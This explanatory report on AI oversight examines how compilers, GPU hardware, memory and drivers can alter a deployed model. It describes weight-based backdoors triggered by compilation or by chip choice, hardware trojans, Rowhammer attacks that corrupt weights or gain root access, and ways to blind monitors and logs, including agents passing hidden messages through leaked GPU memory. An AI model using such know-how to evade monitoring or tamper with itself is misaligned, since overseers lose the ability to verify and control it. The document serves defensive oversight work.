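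*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a few lines of code. The code fills a 100-by-100 table with 0.01 and uses a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of all the entries. The exact answer is 10,000 times 0.0001, or 1. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.99999994, and its successor, the H100, returns 0.99999905. The A100's answer is the closest number below 1 that the 32-bit format can hold, and the H100's is 16 such steps below 1. The answers differ, though neither chip is faulty, because the software picks a different GPU program for each chip and the two programs group the additions differently.

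Compilers regroup arithmetic too. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled a tiny model that multiplied its input by 0.1, added 0.3, subtracted 0.1 and divided by the square root of 1. The compiler worked out the constants in advance and produced a program that multiplied by 0.1 and added 0.2. The two versions are algebraically the same, but they round at different places in floating point, so the last digits of their results can differ. The shorter version is faster, mainly because the chip fetches less from memory.

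### Three meanings of "the same model"

If the last digits nearly always differ, we need a more exact way to ask whether a compiler preserved a model. Chen and colleagues offer three, all for classifiers, which are models that score each category and choose the one with the highest score. M(x) denotes the original model's scores on input x, C(x) denotes the compiled model's scores on the same input, and argmax denotes the category with the highest score.

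- Semantic equivalence: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input. All the scores are identical.
- Decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input. Scores may differ, but the choice never does.
- Observable decision equivalence: argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every input in a finite sample, usually a random one.

They then tested three widely used compilers against these definitions: PyTorch's torch.compile, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. Each compiled three image classifiers for an Intel processor and for an NVIDIA GPU, and they ran 100 random test images through every combination. The scores changed in all 18 combinations, by about a millionth at most, but the chosen category never changed. So the compilers failed the first definition and met the third in every combination.

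An overseer would prefer to rely on the second definition, but no sample can establish that it holds. A hundred agreements in a row are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 3% on similar images. They are even weaker evidence about inputs that somebody has picked because the two versions disagree on them. On such inputs, the top two scores are nearly tied. If a model scores a picture 4.2000001 for "cat" and 4.2000000 for "dog", a change of a millionth can switch its answer from "cat" to "dog".

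### Models that change when compiled

Early work assumed a dishonest compiler. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the TVM compiler so that it added a back door to models while compiling them. The compiled models gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contained a hidden pattern and behaved normally otherwise. The pattern for images was as hard to guess as a 300-bit password. The pattern for text was simpler, at 22 bits, but it doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. Ordinary testing would therefore never trigger the back door. It was in neither the training data nor the weights, so inspecting them would not reveal it.

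*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short Light Blue Touchpaper post by the same researchers, compares the *ImpNet* compiler with Ken Thompson's altered C compiler. The two are similar, but the *ImpNet* compiler doesn't need to reinsert anything into later versions of itself. As with other corrupt compilers, a source review or an independent rebuild can expose the harmful code. Clifford and colleagues also considered an attacker who submits the code to an open project as support for a new chip. The defence then depends on how closely the project's maintainers read contributions.

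Chen and colleagues describe an attack that does not require a dishonest compiler. The attacker prepares a model's weights so that a compiler's ordinary rounding differences will switch on a back door, then publishes the model. A customer downloads it, tests it, finds nothing wrong and activates the back door by compiling the model with an official, unmodified compiler.

The researchers tested this attack on six image classifiers, the largest with about 21 million parameters, using the same three compilers and two kinds of chip. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of a picture. Before compilation, the models chose the attacker's category for pictures with the patch about as often as chance would predict. After compilation, they chose it for between 96.6% and 100% of those pictures. On pictures without the patch, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Four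 published back-door detectors gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean models. The attack also worked with two more compilers, including NVIDIA's TensorRT, and on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the team used to classify text.

In one variant, Chen and colleagues prepared a model whose trigger worked on 99.8% of pictures when torch.compile had built it for a GPU, but only at the chance rate in the five other combinations of compiler and chip. An outside evaluator who compiled the same weights with a different tool, or with the same tool for a CPU, would have found a harmless model, even though the hash of the weight file matched.

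The team also looked for the effect in models that nobody had prepared to show it. They tested the 100 most-downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. One of these, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had more than 220 million downloads. They compiled each model with torch.compile on a GPU and searched for pictures on which the original and compiled versions disagreed. They then replaced the less important parts of each such picture with random values. If what remained still changed the decision at least 80% of the time, they counted it as a natural trigger. They found natural triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

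"Back door" is a strong term for these 31 cases, because nobody planted them, the triggers cover a fairly large part of the picture, and finding them took a deliberate search. But they show that a compiler can break decision equivalence even when nobody has tampered with it. Compilation changed at least one decision in about a third of these popular models, and the search may have missed cases in the rest.

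Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence, which means training the model a little further on clean data. In three of the prepared models, it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, still well above the 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. Natural triggers also survived fine-tuning. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a compiler's changes are correct, does not yet help much. The existing tool they considered covers a limited set of transformations and checks for logic errors, which don't include rounding.

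### The same weights on a different GPU

Möller and colleagues kept the software the same and changed only the chip. Their attacker chooses an input, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies that input correctly on one GPU and wrongly on another. The change of GPU triggers the error, so the input needs no patch or hidden pattern.

The experiments used five NVIDIA devices from three generations (an H100, an A100, a virtual slice of an A100, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000) and three common image classifiers, with 100 attempts for each pair of devices. In 32-bit arithmetic, the success rate averaged 94% or better for each device and model, except on ResNet-18, where the A100 and its virtual slice gave bit-identical results and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Making a model misbehave on exactly one device was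 harder, but it still worked in 64% to 99% of attempts. Planting several inputs in one model was harder still, and the success rate fell below half beyond four inputs.

The attack worked almost as well in 32-bit precision as in 16-bit, although other researchers had suggested higher precision as a remedy. There is also no single faulty operation to fix. Möller and colleagues traced the disagreement by moving half-finished calculations from one GPU to another. In the vision transformer, it came mostly from the first layer, at least for some pairs of GPUs. In the other two models, it built up gradually across many layers.

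Their tests of possible defences gave mixed results.

| Defence | How often the planted input still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding random noise to the input | Little change up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps the format allows, then a rapid fall |
| Processing inputs in batches of a different size | Anywhere from nearly always to almost never, depending on the model and GPUs |
| Switching parts of the calculation from 32 to 16 bits | About 25%, 20% and 10% for the three models |
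| One step of fine-tuning | 6.0%, 0.3% and 0% |
| Three steps of fine-tuning | 0.6%, 0.2% and 0% |

Fine-tuning worked much better here than against the compiler attack, probably because Möller and colleagues used one input so close to the boundary between two categories that a small change to the model could reclassify it, while Chen and colleagues' trigger worked on nearly any picture. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the deployed model is no longer the one that somebody tested, and the evaluator has to repeat the tests and record a new hash.

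Replaying a decision on different hardware could also mislead an investigator. Suppose a model running on H100s in production makes a harmful decision, the log records it correctly, and the investigator replays the same input on an A100 in the laboratory. If the replay gives a harmless answer, the investigator would naturally conclude that the log is wrong.

Both teams worked almost entirely with small classifiers, and neither tested a model that writes text. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a single reply, and one changed token can alter everything after it, so near-ties have many more chances to affect the output. It is unknown whether an attacker could steer those changes towards a chosen result in a large language model.

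### What a test before compilation is worth

These experiments undermine the common practice of approving a model's weights after testing them in ordinary PyTorch. The test covers one version of the model, but the operator may serve another, with a different compiler, chip, batching and precision. For most models the two versions will almost always agree, so an evaluator can reasonably expect similar accuracy. That agreement doesn't rule out a back door, however, because Chen and colleagues' prepared models agreed with their originals just as closely.

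Testers can run the compiled model on the kind of chip that will serve it, and record the compiler version and settings along with the hash of the weights. This prevents a model from passing its tests and then causing harm in service because it was compiled differently or run on a different chip. It doesn't find a trigger the tester hasn't thought of, and some of the tools that search for triggers work badly on compiled models. Many need to trace how each score depends on each part of the input, and compilers usually remove the code for doing that.

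PyTorch's compiler works while the model is running and can recompile parts of it when conditions change, such as the size of an input, so there may be no fixed program to test. An overseer who wants to test the same program that users are served has to ask the operator to compile it in advance and freeze it, or at least to log each recompilation.

### How a compiler bug degraded Claude

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another, a bad configuration, put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was a bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs.

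The bug affected the last step in producing each token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. On TPUs, the model is split across dozens of chips, each holding only some of the probabilities, so even finding the most likely token requires coordination between them.

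In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU's vector units work natively in 32, and XLA, the TPU's compiler, converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed. The engineers added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to a compiler setting that was working as intended. They rewrote their code to account for it and then removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

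It had been hiding a worse problem. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method can be inaccurate about unlikely tokens, which hardly matters, but on TPUs, for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely token. The test code that Anthropic sent to the XLA engineers gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

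Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Its status-page incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from 26 August to 5 September for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. According to the postmortem, engineers restored the old code for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the Haiku fault lasted almost two weeks, but Anthropic's dates come to about ten days.

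The bug was hard to find partly because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The other two faults were producing different symptoms at the same time, and the worse one affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

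Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the problem, which is the most worrying detail for an overseer. Anthropic explains this partly by saying that Claude often recovers well from a single mistake, so an occasional dropped token may not change a test score. The company learned of the problem largely from users. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ quotes a sceptical programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test for the bug only printed its results, whereas a proper automated test would check them every time the code changed. His criticism is reasonable, because a small test that checked whether the best token was still on the list would have been far more sensitive to this bug than a general benchmark.

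All three oversight claims could have been true during those ten days, even though the model was performing worse than it had in its tests. The bug could also have impaired any language-model monitor that used the same sampling code on those TPUs.

Anthropic fixed the problem by replacing the approximate method with an exact one and doing more of the computation in 32-bit precision, which was slightly slower. Google had to correct the compiler, because the part of XLA that generates TPU code is closed source.

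### Bugs in open and closed compilers

An open compiler might not have prevented these problems, since PyTorch's compiler is public and has also produced silent errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,542 reports about it from April 2023 to April 2025 and identified 116 confirmed bugs that made a compiled model give wrong results with no crash or warning. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority in the last year of that period. Of these, 57 described such silent errors, almost as many as described crashes in the compiler. One such bug prevented OLMo, an open language model, from training properly.

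These are ordinary mistakes and have little to do with rounding. The most common kind, about a fifth of the total, involved operations that overwrite data in place. The compiler didn't account for two names referring to the same memory, so a change made under one name didn't appear under the other. In another kind, the compiler reused an earlier compiled version of the model after part of the model had changed.

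Five of the best available testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the compiler bugs on which Li and colleagues tried them, and none of the bugs that arose while the compiler was working out the model's structure. The researchers then had a language model modify existing tests to resemble the conditions behind known bugs, which exposed 23 new ones. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and gave 14 of them high priority.

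*Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) allows a rough comparison of an open and a closed compiler. Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, had AI agents write a tool that generates random programs, compiles them and checks whether compilation changed what they do. After three days it had found 40 programs that ptxas, NVIDIA's closed code generator, compiled wrongly. A week later the number was about 80, though some of these probably shared a cause. AMD's open compiler produced errors at roughly the same rate. This was one person's informal experiment, but it provides no evidence that publishing the source made AMD's compiler more correct.

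Openness made a difference once Lebar had found the bugs. By the time of writing, AMD had fixed five of them and Lebar could apply the fixes immediately, whereas users of ptxas have to wait for NVIDIA. The agents could also read the source of AMD's compiler, and they reported a plausible bug every four minutes. A few hours of this reading, which also covered the compiler for ordinary processors, cost more than $10,000. The agents were sometimes wrong, and the bugs they found this way were less serious on average. But one was very serious. In rare cases the compiler split a memory write that must happen all at once into two, which can silently corrupt data. Lebar thinks this bug would have been very hard to find by random testing, and suspects that AI agents may soon be able to find bugs in ptxas by reading its machine code.

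Open source code helps less against back doors that exploit rounding. The three compilers in Chen and colleagues' main experiments are all open source. A reviewer who read every line would find sensible optimizations and no malicious code, and diverse double-compiling would confirm that the executable matched the source. The back door would still appear, because it depends on weights that someone prepared to exploit the compiler's legitimate behaviour. With the source, an overseer can see which rearrangements the compiler applied and switch some of them off, though someone has to decide whether that is worth a slower model.

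### Circuits that no source code describes

Even if a supplier published all the code for its compiler, driver and firmware, its chips could still contain a circuit that the code doesn't refer to. Engineers call a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture a hardware trojan.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a back door between a model and the chip that runs it. The altered model classifies pictures correctly on any normal machine, even pictures that contain the trigger, so testing the model alone does not reveal the back door. On the altered chip, the trigger produced the attacker's answer every time on three small image benchmarks and nearly every time on ImageNet, a larger one. The extra circuitry added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use, less than the normal variation between good copies of the same chip.

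The threat is narrower than it appears from those figures. Amgain and colleagues consider custom chips for small devices and explicitly exclude commercial GPUs. They assume an attacker who controls the chip's design or manufacture and can also change the weights. The customer can't easily discover the change by comparing weights, because reading them back from a finished device is usually impractical. The researchers conclude that hardware tests would miss the trojan because it is so small and so rarely active, but they didn't run any. They also acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of trojans in AI accelerators outside the laboratory.

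A trojan can also enter through the software that designs the chip. FINN, an open-source tool developed at AMD, turns a trained model into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip that its owner can reconfigure after purchase. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a trojan that enters the circuit while FINN is generating it and leaves the original model and weights unchanged. None of the checks in the design process detected it. On a real circuit board, it reduced the model's accuracy as planned and left the speed almost the same. A count triggers the trojan, rather than a particular input, so a short acceptance test could end before it switches on. *FINN-Tro* leaves deeper networks for later work and presents stricter checks during design as the natural remedy.

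An overseer has fewer options against a trojan built into the chip at the factory, which only the supplier or its manufacturer could insert. Running the same model on another maker's chip can expose the trojan, since the second chip is unlikely to contain the same circuit. But the overseer has to try an input that triggers the trojan and distinguish its effect from ordinary rounding differences between the two chips.

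## GPU memory that leaks data or changes stored values

A model can still go wrong after its compiler and weight file have passed every check, because other programs may be using the GPU memory that holds its weights. Since 2024, researchers have shown that one program can read data another has left on a GPU and can change values another has stored there.

### How programs share a GPU

Large GPUs are too expensive to leave idle, so owners often let several programs share one. The programs usually take turns, but NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets them run at the same time on different parts of the chip. They may belong to unrelated customers in a cloud, or they may be a model and the monitor that checks it on an AI company's own server.

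*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an NVIDIA GPU keeps programs apart. Each program has its own set of memory addresses, and lookup tables called page tables translate them into physical locations. The driver sets up the tables, and a unit on the GPU applies them whenever a program reads or writes. A program can't reach a location that its tables don't lead to. The tables are stored in the same memory as the programs' data, so isolation depends on nobody altering them.

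GPUs also have a much smaller and faster kind of memory, which *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) calls local memory. Each compute unit has its own. Programs use it as scratch space, for example to hold pieces of the matrices they are multiplying. When one program finishes, the next gets the same memory, so something has to clear it in between.

Isolation should stop a program from reading or changing another program's data, including whatever a finished program leaves behind. Ideally, it should also stop one program from crashing another.

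### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that, in tests of 11 devices from seven vendors, GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm failed to protect leftover data in local memory. Google confirmed that some Imagination GPUs were also affected. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their devices were unaffected, and the tests found no leak on Intel's. Earlier academic work had exposed similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

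The main demonstration used AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer graphics card. Its 84 compute units have 64 kilobytes of local memory each, about 5.5 megabytes in all, and an attacker could read roughly that much each time a GPU program ran. The victim was chatting with a language model of 7 billion weights. One query leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's reply with only occasional missing, repeated or wrong words.

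The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and the victim had to be using a model with public weights. The researchers also replaced one routine in the victim's software with a version that used local memory in a more typical way. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reported that the researchers believed the flaw might also affect data-centre systems, but their demonstration did not involve one.

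Trail of Bits' public notice, *LeftoverLocals* (2024), reports that fixes varied by vendor and device. Imagination had released a fix in December 2023, and Qualcomm had a firmware update for some devices. Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes. An older iPad also appeared to be fixed, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked data when the researchers retested it. AMD was still considering what to do.

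Users had little way of confirming any of this. Apple didn't tell the researchers which devices had received which patches, so they had to retest each device. A user who could not wait for the vendor could edit every GPU program to overwrite its local memory before finishing. But a compiler may remove that step to save time, because nothing reads the values it writes. To check whether the step was still there, the user would have to examine the compiled GPU program, which systems rarely store as a separate file and few tools can analyse.

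A leak like this harms confidentiality but leaves the weights unchanged and the log of requests true. The log omits reads of leftover memory, which the GPU doesn't record, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a theft took place. The monitoring claim also has a gap, because programs could use the leak to pass messages that a monitor of text wouldn't see. In the test for the flaw, one program filled local memory with a known number, and another program that was supposed to be isolated from it read the number back. This matters for monitoring only if an AI system controls the program at each end, but a company running many AI agents on shared GPUs could meet that condition.

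Published source code would probably not have prevented LeftoverLocals. AMD publishes its kernel driver, and its GPUs still leaked data. Reviewers find it harder to notice a missing step than a wrong one. A test program of fewer than ten lines exposed the flaw without access to the source code. The source would have been more useful afterwards, for confirming that a fix did what the vendor said.

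Researchers have continued to find other kinds of leaks. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues cite two attacks from 2025, Pixnapping and NVBleed, which recover private data from side effects of a GPU's work. They also cite a finding that messages between a CPU and a GPU can reveal information even in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data passing between the two.

### GPUHammer and the flipped bit

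Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells packed closely in rows. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can make charge leak from cells in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer.

Researchers have studied the Rowhammer effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it in a GPU's own memory. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, which is common on graphics cards. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks (sections) they tested.

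The researchers found only eight vulnerable bits in 48 gigabytes of memory, but they needed just one to attack an image classifier. They arranged for one of the victim's model weights to be stored at a vulnerable location, then flipped a single bit of it. Accuracy fell below 1% for all five classifiers they tried, in the worst case from 80% to 0.1%.

The damage is so large because the flipped bit was the highest one in the weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format these models used, flipping that bit multiplies a typical small weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far larger than anything the model adds to it.

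The team reported the problem to NVIDIA in January 2025. NVIDIA confirmed it and recommended that customers turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. ECC would have repaired every flip the team had found. On the A6000, it can slow AI workloads by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory, so some owners leave it off.

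The researchers saw no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than GDDR6. They tested few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place, so testing another memory chip requires buying another GPU.

Publishing the driver or firmware could not have prevented the bit flips, because the weakness is in the memory chips themselves. The chips also contain a defence against Rowhammer, but its design is undocumented. That secrecy slowed the researchers but didn't stop them, and it left customers unable to judge how much protection they had.

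### Weights at loading and weights in use

GPUHammer undermines the usual check on weights, in which an operator hashes the weight file and confirms that it matches before loading the model. If a flipped bit later changes a weight in GPU memory, a second hash will still match because the file on disk hasn't changed. The log will correctly record two successful checks of the file, but the model answering users will no longer be the one that somebody tested. A monitor that reads the model's text will still see what the damaged model writes, but if the monitor is itself a language model, the flipped bit could just as easily be in the monitor.

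The operator can narrow this gap by regularly checking the copy of the weights in GPU memory. Loading can change the weights' format, so the operator needs a second reference hash, taken from the loaded copy before anything can alter it. The check also has to cover every weight, because one that sampled 1% of them would miss a single changed weight 99% of the time.

An option that takes less computation is to give the model a few test questions with known answers every few minutes. The next test would expose a fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, but this method is much weaker against a careful attacker. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues cite research in which at most 25 chosen bit flips were enough to jailbreak language models, making them comply with requests they would normally refuse. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, and it might still answer ordinary test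 questions normally with 25 of those bits changed. The test questions therefore need to include requests that the model should refuse.

### GPUBreach

GPUBreach targeted the page tables instead of the weights. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported in April 2026 that the same University of Toronto group had used flipped bits to take over an entire computer. An ordinary program could corrupt its own page tables and then read and write all of the GPU's memory. The experiments used the RTX A6000 again, with ECC off.

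With that access, the team stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library in 44 of 1,000 attempts and copied weights from a running language model. Their experiment with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix arithmetic, is more important for oversight than these breaches of confidentiality. Changing a single instruction in the GPU's copy of the library cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

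The weights stayed intact while the model gave nonsense answers. An operator who hashed every weight in GPU memory would have got a match, and the weight-integrity claim would have been literally true. To detect the problem, the operator would also have had to check the GPU programs in memory, which users ordinarily cannot inspect.

In the last experiment, the attack spread from the GPU to the main processor through flaws in NVIDIA's driver and gained root access, or complete control of the operating system. It worked even though the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach, was switched on. Someone with root access can turn off a monitor, rewrite a log stored on that machine and load different weights, so none of the three claims holds.

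The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. They also told Google, which paid them $600.

ECC would have stopped the attack, although the team found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on cards of this kind. The team could not produce real bit flips on two other GPUs, including the L4, a data-centre card, and confirmed the takeover of the main processor there only by simulating them. They don't know whether the attack works when NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is on or when a card is divided into partitions.

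The team relied heavily on NVIDIA's published driver source. They modified the driver to find where it puts page tables, then read the code and found dozens of places where it used data from the GPU without checking it. The attack on the main processor worked with driver versions 545 to 580, and NVIDIA had been publishing the source since before version 545. Publication therefore did not prevent the flaws, and it helped the people who exploited them. A closed-source driver would have had the same flaws, but fewer people could have pointed them out. Because the source was public, outsiders could explain exactly what was wrong and propose repairs, such as checking everything the GPU sends and storing page tables away from users' data.

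### GPUThor

ECC was the answer to both of these attacks until August 2026, when the Toronto group published a third. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced far more bit flips than any earlier attack on a GPU. With ECC off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

The number of flips matters because more flips make it likelier that several will fall in the same 16-byte block, the unit that ECC protects on these cards. ECC repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three can produce the same error pattern as a different single flip. ECC then flips a correct bit, leaving four wrong bits and raising no alarm. Across the four cards, the team counted 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three, both on the A5000.

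Those counts come from tests with ECC off. The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards didn't offer the option. On the A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one an hour, and one silent three-bit error. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gains root access on all four cards with ECC on, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

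Both kinds of error led to root access there. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, while the detected errors required it to be off. The detected errors were exploitable because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the damage. Finding usable errors took the team about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

Unlike the earlier attacks, GPUThor affects the logging claim. The GPU's count of corrected errors, which an overseer might reasonably use as evidence that the memory is healthy, included the silent error even though the data was now wrong. The counter also stops being reliable after a few thousand errors. The researchers recommend watching for a sudden rise, which is still a useful warning, but a low count doesn't prove that the weights are intact.

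On these workstation cards, a detected error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets it. If a monitor runs on that GPU and the model runs on another, the model may keep answering users unmonitored. This depends on how the operator wrote the serving software, so an overseer should ask what happens when the monitor fails to respond. The A100 and later data-centre cards can limit the failure to the program that encountered the error.

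NVIDIA learned of the attack in April 2026 and published a new notice with different advice in August. Its July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), had cited the GPUHammer paper as showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", which was correct for the attack known at the time. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. OSG adds that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem.

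NVIDIA has not published how its ECC works, so the team had to infer it from the errors they caused. Publishing the design would have let customers confirm its limits sooner, though the GPUHammer researchers had already warned in 2025 that several flips at once might get past ECC. The 10-millisecond delay is a better example of what a reviewer with the complete driver and firmware source might have found in advance. Access to the source would not have stopped the bits from flipping. The researchers propose stronger error correction and memory that counts how often programs access each row, both of which require new hardware.

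### Are data-centre cards affected?

The results so far depend heavily on the card. Nobody in these studies caused a bit flip on a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind that most large AI models run on.

| Card | Memory | GPUHammer, 2025 | GPUThor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (workstation) | GDDR6 | Flips | Flips, and root access with ECC on |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 (workstation) | GDDR6 | No result reported | Flips; not tested with ECC on |
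| A10, L4, L40 (data centre) | GDDR6 | No result reported | No flips |
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | GDDR6X | No result reported | No flips |
| A30 (data centre) | HBM2 | No result reported | No flips |
| A100 (data centre) | HBM | No flips | No result reported |

NVIDIA also says that the GPUThor technique produced no flips on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM. The Next Web repeats a report that the attack could still work on the A100, but Lin and colleagues argue only that the A100 uses the same class of error correction, so three flipped bits in one block would get past it too. They have not shown that anyone can flip even one bit on an A100. Newer memory types, including the HBM3 in NVIDIA's H100, have additional error correction inside the memory chip. This hides single flips, though researchers have overcome similar protection in ordinary computer memory.

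A failure to flip bits is fairly weak evidence of safety. The researchers can't tell whether the unaffected cards are sound or have a different built-in defence that needs a different approach. The A6000 is a reason for caution, because better technique alone raised its bit flips from 16 per gigabyte to more than 114,000 in about a year. An overseer can reasonably treat Rowhammer as a present danger on the four workstation cards and an unproven one on HBM cards, but should expect to revisit that judgment.

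The danger also depends on who can run code on the GPU. These attacks are useful to someone who can only run ordinary programs on the card, such as another cloud customer, an intruder with a stolen account, or an AI agent that writes and runs its own GPU programs. A dishonest operator does not need Rowhammer, because whoever controls the machine can change the weights directly. An operator can remove most of the risk by keeping the monitor, and any model whose weights matter, on GPUs where no customer or agent can run its own code.

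## Drivers, firmware and management controllers

An operator who keeps strangers' code off a GPU still relies on the software that runs the GPU and its server. In December 2026 the South Korean company NHN Cloud disclosed that an attacker had entered one of its AI data centres through a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. Other attackers have installed their own firmware on servers, which can survive a complete reinstall of the operating system.

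### What a GPU driver can reach

Processors run code at different levels of privilege. An ordinary program, such as a typical monitor, runs at the lowest level. It can use only the memory that the operating system assigns to it, and it must go through the operating system to open a file, send a message or start another program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a higher level and has access to everything because it enforces these limits. Linux loads NVIDIA's kernel driver into the kernel, with no barrier between the driver and the rest of the kernel. A serious flaw in the driver can therefore be as bad as a flaw in the operating system itself.

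An intruder who takes control of the driver on a server that also runs the monitor can read the monitor's memory, change its verdicts or switch it off. Each reply also reaches the monitor through the kernel, which could pass it a harmless text while the user gets a different one. Log entries pass through the kernel on their way to the disk, so they could be altered too. The monitor is unlikely to detect any of this, because it gets its information about the system from the kernel.

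The driver also controls a second route into memory. GPUs copy data to and from the server's main memory without going through the main processor, since that is faster, and the driver tells them where to copy. The IOMMU can confine a GPU to certain areas of that memory, but it doesn't protect against a driver that mishandles the data the GPU writes to those areas, as the GPUBreach attack showed.

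How much an intruder gains depends on where the kernel driver runs. Cloud companies separate their customers mainly with containers or virtual machines. A container gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the machine, but all the containers on a server share one kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides a physical server into virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and keeps them isolated from one another.

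| Arrangement | Where NVIDIA's privileged software runs | What an intruder who controls it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Containers sharing a server | The host's kernel | The whole server, including other customers' containers |
| Virtual machine with a GPU to itself | The virtual machine's own kernel | That virtual machine and its GPU; reaching the host takes a second flaw |
| Virtual machines sharing a GPU | Each virtual machine's kernel, plus a Virtual GPU Manager on the host | The host and its other virtual machines, if the flaw is in the manager |

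Containers are the weakest of these, because a container that uses a GPU must be able to send requests directly to the host's kernel driver. The operator can block most other contact between the container and the host, but not these requests.

Moving the monitor to another machine protects its code and verdicts from a compromised driver. But the monitor still reads whatever the compromised server forwards, which may be inaccurate. The overseer gets better evidence if the monitor sits on the server's only network route out, because every reply to a user must then pass through it.

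### NVIDIA's bulletin of September 2026

Flaws in this software are common. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA listed 114 of them in a single bulletin, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The GPU driver accounted for 98, including flaws in its kernel-mode layer and firmware. Most were familiar programming errors, such as reading or writing outside the intended area of memory, or using memory after releasing it. NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity and the other 35 as medium.

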